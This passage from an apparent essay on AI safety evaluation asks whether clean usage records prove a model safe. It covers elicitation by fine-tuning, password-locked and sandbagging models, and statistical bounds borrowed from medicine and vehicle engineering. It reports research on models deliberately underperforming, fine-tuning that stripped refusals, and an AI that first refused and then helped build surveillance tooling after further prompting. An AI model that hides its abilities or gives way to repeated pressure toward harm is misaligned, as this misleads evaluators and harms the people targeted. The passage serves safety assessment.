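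Other results suggest that the teacher contributed more than a cue. Muennighoff and colleagues also list scores for two other models of the same size, which outside groups trained on reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ and from R1.

| Fine-tuned model | Teacher | Examples | Its AIME score | Teacher's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| s1, without added thinking time | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
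| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1 distillation | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

Every student model scored below its teacher, and the students of better teachers scored higher. The number of training examples predicts the order less well, since Sky-T1 had 17 times as many as s1 and scored lower. Four models and one 30-problem exam are weak evidence, but the follow-up to s1 fits the pattern. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that s1.1 was trained on R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe s1.1 as better than s1.

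A good teacher might still only demonstrate more clearly something the student could already do. Training without a teacher helps separate the two explanations. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for its own correct answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the R1 project developed, reports that this model scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model. The 47.0% score is close to what s1 reached with 1,000 examples.

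From these numbers, I think roughly the first twenty points were latent in the model, because it could reach them by learning from its own attempts. The next twenty-five more likely came from R1, though a longer run of reinforcement learning might have produced some of them too.

DeepSeek's larger experiment shows how much a model can improve without a teacher. R1-Zero started as V3-Base, DeepSeek's own base model, and reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, at a cost of about $202,000. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. As a group, these words appeared from the start, which suggests that the training amplified habits the base model already had. V3-Base may have memorised some of the exam problems, because its training data ran to July 2024, after the exam. But R1, the finished model, scored 78.8%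 on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, compared with 43.2% for V3.

The misuse risk from distillation depends partly on whether the teacher model was open or hosted. Anyone who could download a Llama model distilled from R1 could also download R1, which was stronger, so the distillation mainly made the ability cheaper to run. Gemini was a hosted model that Google could monitor and withdraw. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on its output, which moved some of its ability into weights that nobody can withdraw.

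### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Mathematics scores are weak evidence of whether fine-tuning could make a released model dangerous. OpenAI tested this directly before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and did not release the resulting models.

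A short additional stage of training brought the released model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its ability. The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of 20%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite being trained specifically for that task. Its score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints.

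It is hard to say how far the fine-tuned model was from OpenAI's danger threshold, because the threshold isn't a score. In biology, a model reaches the threshold, which OpenAI calls High capability, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues relied on a comparison with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

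A month earlier, OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may have been only slightly below that threshold. In hacking, Wallace and colleagues considered every model they had evaluated to be well below the High threshold.

OpenAI had an interest in a result that let it release the model, but it also used training methods that few attackers could match. The study's main weakness as a worst-case estimate is that it covers only the methods of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and the possibility that attackers could restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen twice as much biological data, so restoring that knowledge may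 not help much.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near its level. That is a reasonable argument for a single release, since withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little. But as they acknowledge, the argument can fail over a series of releases. If each developer adds a little to what is already available, open models could reach a dangerous level without any one release appearing to matter.

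### Improving a hacking agent for $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and two other institutions, found a larger gain with a much smaller budget in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They gave an imagined attacker 8 GPU-hours, worth less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. They limited compute partly because proposed laws have used it to decide which modified models to cover. The attacker had an open-weight Qwen2.5 programming model and could retry tasks, allow longer attempts, rewrite the prompt after failures, redesign the scaffold or fine-tune the model.

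On 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a high school competition, the agent originally succeeded in 58% of single attempts. Within the budget, the best method improved that rate by more than 40%. If the gain is relative, the final rate was above 81%.

The largest gain came from having the model revise its own prompt after each failure, not from fine-tuning. This method leaves the weights unchanged and did better than retrying alone. The comparison overstates the gain, however, because the starting figure counts one attempt and the improved figure counts success on any of several.

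Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on a separate set of 54 tasks and trained the model on the 33 successful runs. After five passes through these runs, the model did consistently better on tasks it had not seen. All the examples were the model's own work, so this is about as clear a case of elicitation as fine-tuning can provide. Ten passes made the model's attempts more alike, which helped when the agent had a single try but hurt when it had many, because later tries tended to repeat earlier ones.

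Wallace and colleagues got almost nothing from training gpt-oss on hacking tasks, but this result is compatible with the other study's. OpenAI's test counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so its baseline included the benefit of retrying. gpt-oss had also received extensive training as an agent before release. Even examples from a stronger OpenAI model didn't improve it noticeably, whereas Gemini's examples greatly improved a Qwen model that had no comparable training in long reasoning. Fine-tuning seems to add the most when the developer did the least such training before release.

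According to both studies, retrying works only when a failed attempt has few consequences. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws can start again as often as the budget allows. On a live system, repeated failures can lock an account or alert the defenders, so the chance of success on a single attempt matters more. Fine-tuning on past successes can improve that chance.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

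In all these cases, nobody knows how much ability the training failed to bring out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with how well the model did with the password.

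On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a long answer provides hundreds of tokens to learn from, while a choice among four options provides at most two bits of information. Training on one subject also tended to recover performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

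The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it received. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better at a task than the people or systems available to demonstrate it.

Reinforcement learning often worked when there were no good examples to train on but answers could be checked. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model sometimes answered correctly. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there was hardly anything to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens.

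In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover. Besides ordinary password locks, they used circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity moves away from its original pattern. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken model. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

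Researchers have since tried to get the same result without training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that uses about 40 pairs of recordings of a model's internal activity. Each pair has one recording with the ability showing and one with it hidden. The method reaches its limit with circuit breaking. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also intervenes while the model runs, on open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of lock. These methods could reduce the resources needed for testing, but recording a password-locked model with its ability showing requires the password. A tester who suspects a hidden ability in an ordinary model has no such reference. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*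 (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

### Why the artificial cases may be too easy

Researchers create a password lock by adding a simple rule to a model that has just practised the task. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a natural hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways and be further from the model's normal behaviour. Their models' weak answers also imitated competent ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. In a small-scale check, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

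In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify models that another team had trained to underperform. Training again brought out the hidden abilities, but the paper also cautions that it may work less well on a model that underperforms because of goals it developed itself or its own reasoning about the situation. Both kinds of hidden-ability model in the study came from a single Llama model.

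If reasoning was latent in Qwen2.5, it took 1,000 carefully chosen examples to bring it out in the s1 experiment, and 1,000 random ones achieved far less. A password-locked model often needed only one. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a tester who tried a handful of examples because that had worked on locked models could easily have missed Qwen2.5's reasoning ability.

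These experiments also help in judging OpenAI's null result on hacking. Fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities most reliably when there was an automatic check for success, tasks the model sometimes solved, and examples from a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues had all three, so their failure to improve the model much on those challenges is fairly good evidence that little was hidden there. The evidence is weaker for the simulated networks. No model succeeded on them without hints, so training had no unaided successes to reinforce, and a score of zero leaves more room for an ability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out through training.

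## How much a clean record proves when elicitation improves

Better scaffolds, larger compute budgets and fine-tuning have brought out abilities that earlier uses of the same or nearly the same weights did not show. A clean record from those earlier uses still proves something, and statisticians can estimate how much. If something has gone right *n* times in a row, its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

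Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons when keyhole surgery was growing fast and some teams were reporting no deaths. A team with 100 clean operations could claim a death rate of no more than about 3%, but not zero. By the same rule, a million clean uses of an AI model would support a claim of no more than about three catastrophes per million uses.

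The rule follows from one line of algebra. If each use fails with probability *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance that all *n* go well is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a failure rate above 3/*n* would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.

That describes how surprising the record would be. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To get such a probability, people have to add what they believed about the rate beforehand. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show how much these prior beliefs matter, using the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167.

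The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. Someone who expected the two agents to be about equally safe, and was 95% sure that the new one was less than five times as dangerous, would get an upper limit of 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues also tried several starting beliefs that statisticians use to express ignorance, and the limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. When nothing has gone wrong yet, the data are often too weak to override the starting belief, and no starting belief is neutral.

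The quality of the record matters too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients took part and for how long. In AI safety, people can easily overlook failed attempts to cause a catastrophe, even though nobody would overlook a catastrophe itself.

### Where better elicitation breaks the rule

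The rule of three applies to the future only if future uses resemble past ones. Suppose skilled people ran the model in a strong scaffold with a large budget in only 100 of a million clean uses. For uses of that kind, *n* is 100 and the upper limit is 3% per use instead of three in a million, because the other 999,900 uses tested a weaker system. If strong scaffolds become common and the next million uses include 10,000 of this kind, the record is compatible with as many as 300 incidents.

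The trials may also not be independent. If a million people ask for help with similar emails, they have in effect repeated a few tests many times, so the effective *n* is far smaller than a million.

Some of these problems would remain even if elicitation methods didn't improve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send deployed models billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably be missed in testing but occur often in use. Testing enough queries would catch such failures, but not those that arise only in kinds of use the tests don't cover.

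### A worked example with a million clean uses

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a latent dangerous capability. If it does, each use has probability *q* of reaching that capability and causing recorded harm. If it doesn't, no use can cause that harm. The model is then used a million times with no recorded harm.

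*q* is the product of three rates. Perhaps one use in 10,000 is an attempt to do serious harm, the set-up brings out the capability in one such attempt in 1,000, and one in ten of those attempts ends in recorded harm. *q* is then one in 100 million. Better elicitation raises the second rate. If set-ups succeed in one attempt in ten, *q* rises a hundredfold. If they succeed every time, it rises a thousandfold, which is the most that elicitation can raise it. *q* could still rise further if a larger share of uses were attempts to do serious harm.

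By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief after *n* clean uses should be

P(capability exists | clean record) = 0.5(1 − q)^n / [0.5(1 − q)^n + 0.5]

The table gives the results for three values of *q*, followed by the chance of an incident in the next million uses.

| *q* during the record | Chance of a clean record if the capability exists | Belief that it exists, after the record | Incident in next million uses, *q* unchanged | *q* 100 times higher | *q* 1,000 times higher |
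|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 49.75% | 0.5% | 31% | Almost 50% |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 27% | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

In the bottom row, a million clean uses are close to proof that the capability is absent, while in the top row the same record raises the probability of its absence by a quarter of a percentage point. The two rows differ only in how likely those uses were to reveal the capability.

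Improvement also increases the risk most in the top row. An observer who expects conditions to stay the same can reasonably regard the next million uses as fairly safe, since the chance of an incident is only 0.5%. A hundredfold improvement in elicitation raises that chance to 31%, even though *q* is then one in a million, well within the limit of three in a million that the record seemed to guarantee. Only the thousandfold rise, to one in 100,000, exceeds that limit. The limit was never very reassuring, because a rate of three in a million means about three incidents in the next million uses, which may be tolerable for minor harms but not for catastrophes.

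If *q* stays constant, a clean record offers some protection whatever its value. An incident would probably have happened already if *q* were high, and probably still won't happen if *q* is low. With a 50% starting belief, the chance of an incident in the next million uses is at most about 17%, which occurs when *q* is about nine in ten million. Better elicitation removes this protection because the capability can stay hidden under a very low *q* while the record accumulates, then cause harm once *q* is high. The chance of an incident can then approach the full 50%.

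The 50% is an assumption. With the *q* in the top row, an observer who starts at 1% would be at 0.99% after the record, and would put the probability of an incident after a thousandfold improvement at about 1%. A clean record from a period of weak elicitation barely changes the estimates of either sceptics or worriers.

### A pessimistic assumption can make the record look better

Assuming that users would have found a dangerous capability easily (a high *q*) makes the clean record look like strong evidence that the capability is absent. The observer then worries less, so this assumption is less cautious than it may seem. A cautious observer would assume a low *q* during the record and a high one afterwards.

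Winkler and colleagues describe a real case of the same problem. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the rate of false alarms at no more than 3 in 13,000. That apparently cautious figure gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while an estimate of that rate based on all the information available about the test gave 5.3%. Overstating the rate of false alarms had made the positive result look less likely to be true. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the general point that whether a starting belief is conservative depends on the observations, the statistical model and the claim under assessment.

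How far to accept an argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also depends on *Q*. The paper rejects the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. It argues that after 60 years without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment in AI systems, Bayesian reasoning demands more scepticism about a near-term existential catastrophe. The slogan is wrong, because a clean record always lowers the probability that the danger exists, if only slightly. But the size of the update depends on how likely the danger was to become visible. For most of those 60 years, AI systems were so weak that neither side would have expected to see recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment, so those decades are very weak evidence. The paper's data end in 2025, and it grants that they don't rule out a later acceleration.

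### Hazards that rise smoothly

Whether *q* can jump a thousandfold depends on how the danger changes with better elicitation. If the danger rises smoothly, its size at one level of elicitation is some evidence of its size at the next.

Jones and colleagues found a smooth pattern in a related problem. The probability that a query produces dangerous instructions varies continuously, even though each answer either contains them or doesn't. They estimated this probability for each query in a small test set, took the ten highest, and fitted a straight line relating a transformed version of those probabilities to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set.

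"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested whether a small set of queries can predict the worst result in a much larger set, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast could be useful even if no query in the small set succeeded, because the method measured how close each one came. The paper also found that many queries, each with a tiny chance of success, can together make at least one success likely.

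These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, and they note that adversaries may adapt to the model. Their method extrapolates to more attempts of the same quality, so it does not account for elicitation that improves the attempts.

A clean record can still put an upper bound on a rising hazard if people know how fast it rises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, defines the hazard rate as the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

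In these terms, the rule of three limits the total. If the hazard over the whole period had added up to more than 3, the chance of a clean record would have been under 5%. This holds whether the hazard was steady or rising, but the implications for the future are very different. Take ten clean years:

| How the hazard changes | Upper limit on next year's hazard | Upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe next year |
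|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 0.3 | 26% |
| It doubles every year | 3 | 95% |
| It grows tenfold every year | 27 | Almost 100% |

When the hazard doubles every year, next year's hazard is as large as that of the previous ten years combined. Ten clean years are then no stronger evidence of safety than one clean year at next year's level, and a longer record would not change this. The limits are worst cases at 95% confidence, so the actual hazard may be far lower.

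### Hazards that begin at a threshold

Some dangers appear only above a certain level of ability. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes hypothetical software with a fatal flaw that its current environment never triggers. The software could run there for a thousand years without a problem and then fail when someone moved it. The post argues that a thousand hours of operation in the old environment carry no more weight than one hour.

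That is true of a perfect threshold. If the chance of harm was exactly zero under the old conditions, a clean record was certain whether or not the flaw existed, so even a long one is no evidence about the flaw. In the worked example, *q* would be zero and the observer would stay at 50%.

Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up for each month that a system of a given capability is in the world, while step hazard builds up with each advance in capability, however slowly it comes. Gan applies the distinction to the training of stronger models and to the danger that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It also applies to elicitation. Months of clean use are evidence about the state hazard at the level of elicitation people have reached, but little evidence about the hazard of the next advance in elicitation, such as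 the first scaffold that lets a model finish a week-long operation.

Many real dangers probably lie somewhere between a smooth curve and a perfect threshold. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, the model has to get every one right, and 1,000 people try it once each. Assuming the steps are independent:

| Reliability at each step | Chance that one attempt completes all 20 steps | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Attempts expected to complete 10 steps |
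|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.004% | 4% | 6 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 55% | 28 |
| 80% | 1.2% | Almost 100% | 107 |

The values in the first column rise gradually, and each increase could come from a slightly better prompt or a scaffold that catches a few more mistakes. But to someone who counts only completed attacks, the danger seems to appear suddenly between 60% and 70%. At 60%, a thousand attempts would have a 96% chance of leaving a clean record.

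An observer who also counted attempts that got halfway would have more warning, since these rise from about 1 to 6 to 28 as reliability improves. This supports part of Scott Alexander's argument that small disasters come before large ones. If failed attempts leave traces that others can see, finding none is much better evidence of safety than the absence of catastrophe. A half-finished break-in may show up in somebody's logs, but a half-finished design made with an open-weight model on a private computer will probably go unnoticed.

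### What engineers mean by "proven in use"

Engineers face a similar question when they want to reuse a component with a good history in a new safety system. Standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, allow them to argue that the component is "proven in use". According to Omron, a maker of industrial controls, IEC 61508 requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If the conditions differ in any way, the argument also needs analysis and testing.

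*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on critical software, sets stricter conditions. The software must have stayed the same throughout, with no updates. The environment and the mix of inputs must match the intended future use, and whoever kept the record must have detected every failure. The chapter warns that subtle differences in use can invalidate the conclusion, and that 500,000 hours of operation under such conditions are hard to obtain. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call the information in the standard's annex on statistical evaluation sparse and sometimes misleading.

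A popular AI model would rarely meet these conditions. Its developer may replace the weights under the same name, its users constantly change their prompts and tools, and nobody has a complete record of failures. An open-weight model comes closest to meeting the first condition, because a downloaded copy stays the same until somebody modifies it. However, its developer can't see how people use it.

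Even a large record may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a vehicle's safety monitor failed, but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when it should have. They found that assessors who tried to use such coarse data conservatively could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A record that counts how many times people used an AI model, but omits the scaffold, budget and purpose, is similarly coarse.

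Salako and Muhammad also note that whenever a safeguard steps in, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Likewise, when a chat model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal adds to the clean record but doesn't show whether the model could have done what the user asked.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that the traditional engineering practice of listing all hazards before a system goes into operation is infeasible for AI, because only testing that resembles deployment reveals new capabilities. It therefore calls for evidence that is recent as well as reproducible. By that standard, clean uses from two years ago should count for less than those from last month, even if the weights are identical.

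### Reasoning from the worst belief an assessor could hold

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety engineering, doesn't require a complete starting belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. An assessor states only what the evidence can support, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some very low target. Infinitely many complete beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system after testing, and uses that confidence as the result.

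With no failures in *n* miles, the worst case gives

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where *C* is the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a required limit *p*, *ε* is the developer's stricter target, and *θ* is the confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets that target. The worst belief puts all the remaining doubt on a failure rate right at the edge of the limit, because such a car would be the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

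In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation used the same logic as the rule of three and found that a self-driving car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. This prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the road tests, such as verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car.

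The method can also carry evidence across a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, and its maker wants to use it in another. The assessor adds a second statement, that the failure rate in the new city is no worse than in the old one, and gives a confidence in it. The new miles needed to support the same claim depend heavily on that confidence:

| Confidence that the new conditions are no worse | Further clean miles needed |
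|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles needed in the first city. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong prior reasons to trust the car in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that it is no worse in the second.

Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in the old city reduce confidence that the car is safe in the new one. Two explanations remain possible, that the car is safe in both cities or that it is nearly perfect in the old one and inadequate in the new one. As the old record grows, it fits nearly perfect performance there better, so the second explanation gets more weight. Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true".

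### The 2026 vehicle example

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize assessors for often either reusing old evidence in full or throwing it away. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. Difficult conditions such as rain and poor visibility make up 14% of winter driving scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse.

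They also assume 80% prior confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim they want to support is weaker, that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer. After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the conservative confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. The winter scenarios do the work of about 120 summer ones, so each is worth roughly an eighth of a direct test. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof for brevity, which makes the exact figures harder to check than the general pattern.)

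More winter driving then raises confidence only up to a limit, which depends on the prior assumptions, including the 90% confidence that summer is no worse. Collecting more evidence under the old conditions can't remove doubt about whether those conditions were a fair test.

This is a favourable case for reusing a record because only the car's surroundings change, and weather statistics give a reason to expect the change to help. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work. Better elicitation often changes the system, through a new scaffold or fine-tuned weights.

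The mathematics also applies when the system changes, since Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for a new version of a car as for a new city. It is harder to justify the claim that later conditions are no worse. A car becomes safer as it gets better at driving, but a model that gets better at planning break-ins becomes more dangerous when used by someone who wants to commit one. Anyone who expects scaffolds, budgets and fine-tuning to improve has a reason to believe that later conditions will be worse, and should report low confidence that they will be no worse.

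In Zhao and colleagues' version, low enough confidence that the new conditions are no worse removes all support for the new system. If the assessor is 90% confident that the old system met its target but only 10% confident that the new conditions are no worse, the conservative confidence in the new system is zero, and no amount of testing raises it. The assessor would need other evidence about the new system.

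"No worse" is a claim about the rate of harm, which depends on more than elicitation. The claim can still be defensible if the developer of a hosted model tightens its safeguards faster than users find ways round them, or if defences elsewhere improve. But an assessor who relies on safeguards or outside defences needs evidence about them, and the clean record doesn't provide it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a deliberate change of conditions, in which governments restrict the development of advanced AI and later must decide whether to relax the rules. According to the paper, a lack of incidents during the restrictions would be weak evidence for relaxing them, and probably not enough to show that unrestricted development would be safe. The paper adds that if governments relied on such a record, someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents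 on purpose.

### When more clean uses lower confidence

Even if a system hasn't changed, a very long clean record can also raise doubts about how it was tested. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that tests are independent and let the assessor give some weight to the possibility that failures come in clusters. In their baseline example, confidence first rises with the number of clean tests, then falls. A very long run without failure starts to suggest that the tests were too easy to be representative, or that the people running them were missing failures.

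The result is different if the software might have no faults. Confidence then never falls, but it may level off below certainty. If an assessor starts 70% confident that there are no faults and 10% confident that failures cluster, the conservative confidence can't exceed about 87.5%, however many clean tests follow. The assessor still can't rule out that the software has a fault and the tests have stayed in a region where it never appears.

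An AI model without a dangerous capability is like the software without faults, and a model with a latent one is like software with a fault that the tests keep missing. Ten million more uses of the same kind can't distinguish the two models, but uses of a different kind might. This is one reason it matters whether the public tries a wider range of things than professional testers do.

A few scattered failures can justify more confidence than none. Salako and Zhao found that isolated failures, followed by enough successes, let confidence keep rising towards certainty in cases where a spotless record would eventually lower it. Isolated failures are evidence against clustering, and they show that the tests can trigger failures and that someone is recording them. A period of AI use with some small, well-documented incidents may therefore be better evidence about the risk of larger ones than a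 period with no reported incidents.

### Discounting the record

An assessor who cannot claim that later conditions are no worse might still be able to claim that they are at most *k* times worse. If each later use is up to *k* times as likely to cause harm as each earlier one, the rule of three for later uses becomes

upper limit ≈ 3k / n

If elicitation might later improve a hundredfold, a million clean uses beforehand count as only 10,000 afterwards, and the upper limit on *q* is three in 10,000. If it might improve a thousandfold, they count as only 1,000, and the limit is three in 1,000. In the worked example, the thousandfold rise took *q* to one in 100,000, which is above the original limit but well below three in 1,000. Limits that allow for such improvements rule out very little.

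For a hazard with a true threshold, no value of *k* is large enough, because the earlier rate was zero. If the hazard rises smoothly, *k* has to come from evidence about how much elicitation can still improve on the relevant kind of task. A gain in test scores can't simply be used as *k*, because small gains on each step compound over a long task. In the 20-step attack, raising the reliability of each step from 60% to 70% multiplies the chance of success by about 22.

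## Whether wide public use makes up for weak testing

Discounting a clean safety record because later improvements may get more out of the model assumes that the people who produced the record didn't use the model to its full ability. A defender of the record can reply that no test team matches the public at finding what a model can do. Millions of people have tried prompts, tools and scaffolds that testers would never think of, and some have spent far more than a typical evaluation allows. The defender argues that one of them would have found any dangerous ability within reach.

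### What millions of users look for

The defender is largely right about programming. Millions of developers want much the same thing, can see whether their code runs, and tell one another which methods help. METR's failure to get more out of models with Claude Code and Codex is consistent with this view.

Dangerous tasks are different because few people attempt them, those who do often can't tell whether a plan would have worked, and anyone who succeeds has reason to keep quiet. Suppose 100 million people use a model, one in 100,000 of them tries to do serious harm with it, and one in 100 of those builds a capable scaffold and pays for long runs. The record would then contain strong attempts by only ten people.

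Redwood Research argues that a hypothetical test team of 100 full-time contractors would be larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. A dedicated team is also better at applying known methods to dangerous tasks, though the wider community of people who work on open models is better at inventing general methods. Public use therefore can't replace testing for dangerous abilities, but a test done before release can't include methods that the public invents later.

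Methods developed for harmless work carry over to harmful work. Software that keeps an agent on course through a week of programming would probably help a hacker too. So if skilled programmers can't get a model to finish a week-long project by any means, that is some evidence that a hacker can't get it to carry out a week-long attack. The inference is much weaker for biology, where success may depend on laboratory work that programmers never attempt.

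Even people who misuse a model may leave its most dangerous uses largely untried. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which the study found to be the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, so the proportions may not hold for attackers in general. 80% of these attackers used Claude Code, so the lack of a scaffold doesn't explain the difference.

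The provider's safeguards, such as refusals and account closures, also cut attempts short. The record therefore covers the model together with its safeguards and is weak evidence about the same weights without them.

Safeguards can also miss misuse, which makes a record look cleaner than it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case in which Claude refused to help with state surveillance but gave in after further prompting, and another in which it complied over many sessions without intervention. In a third case, a user who was probably an independent consultant had Claude do much of the engineering on a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on its operator's premises with a local model, so closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

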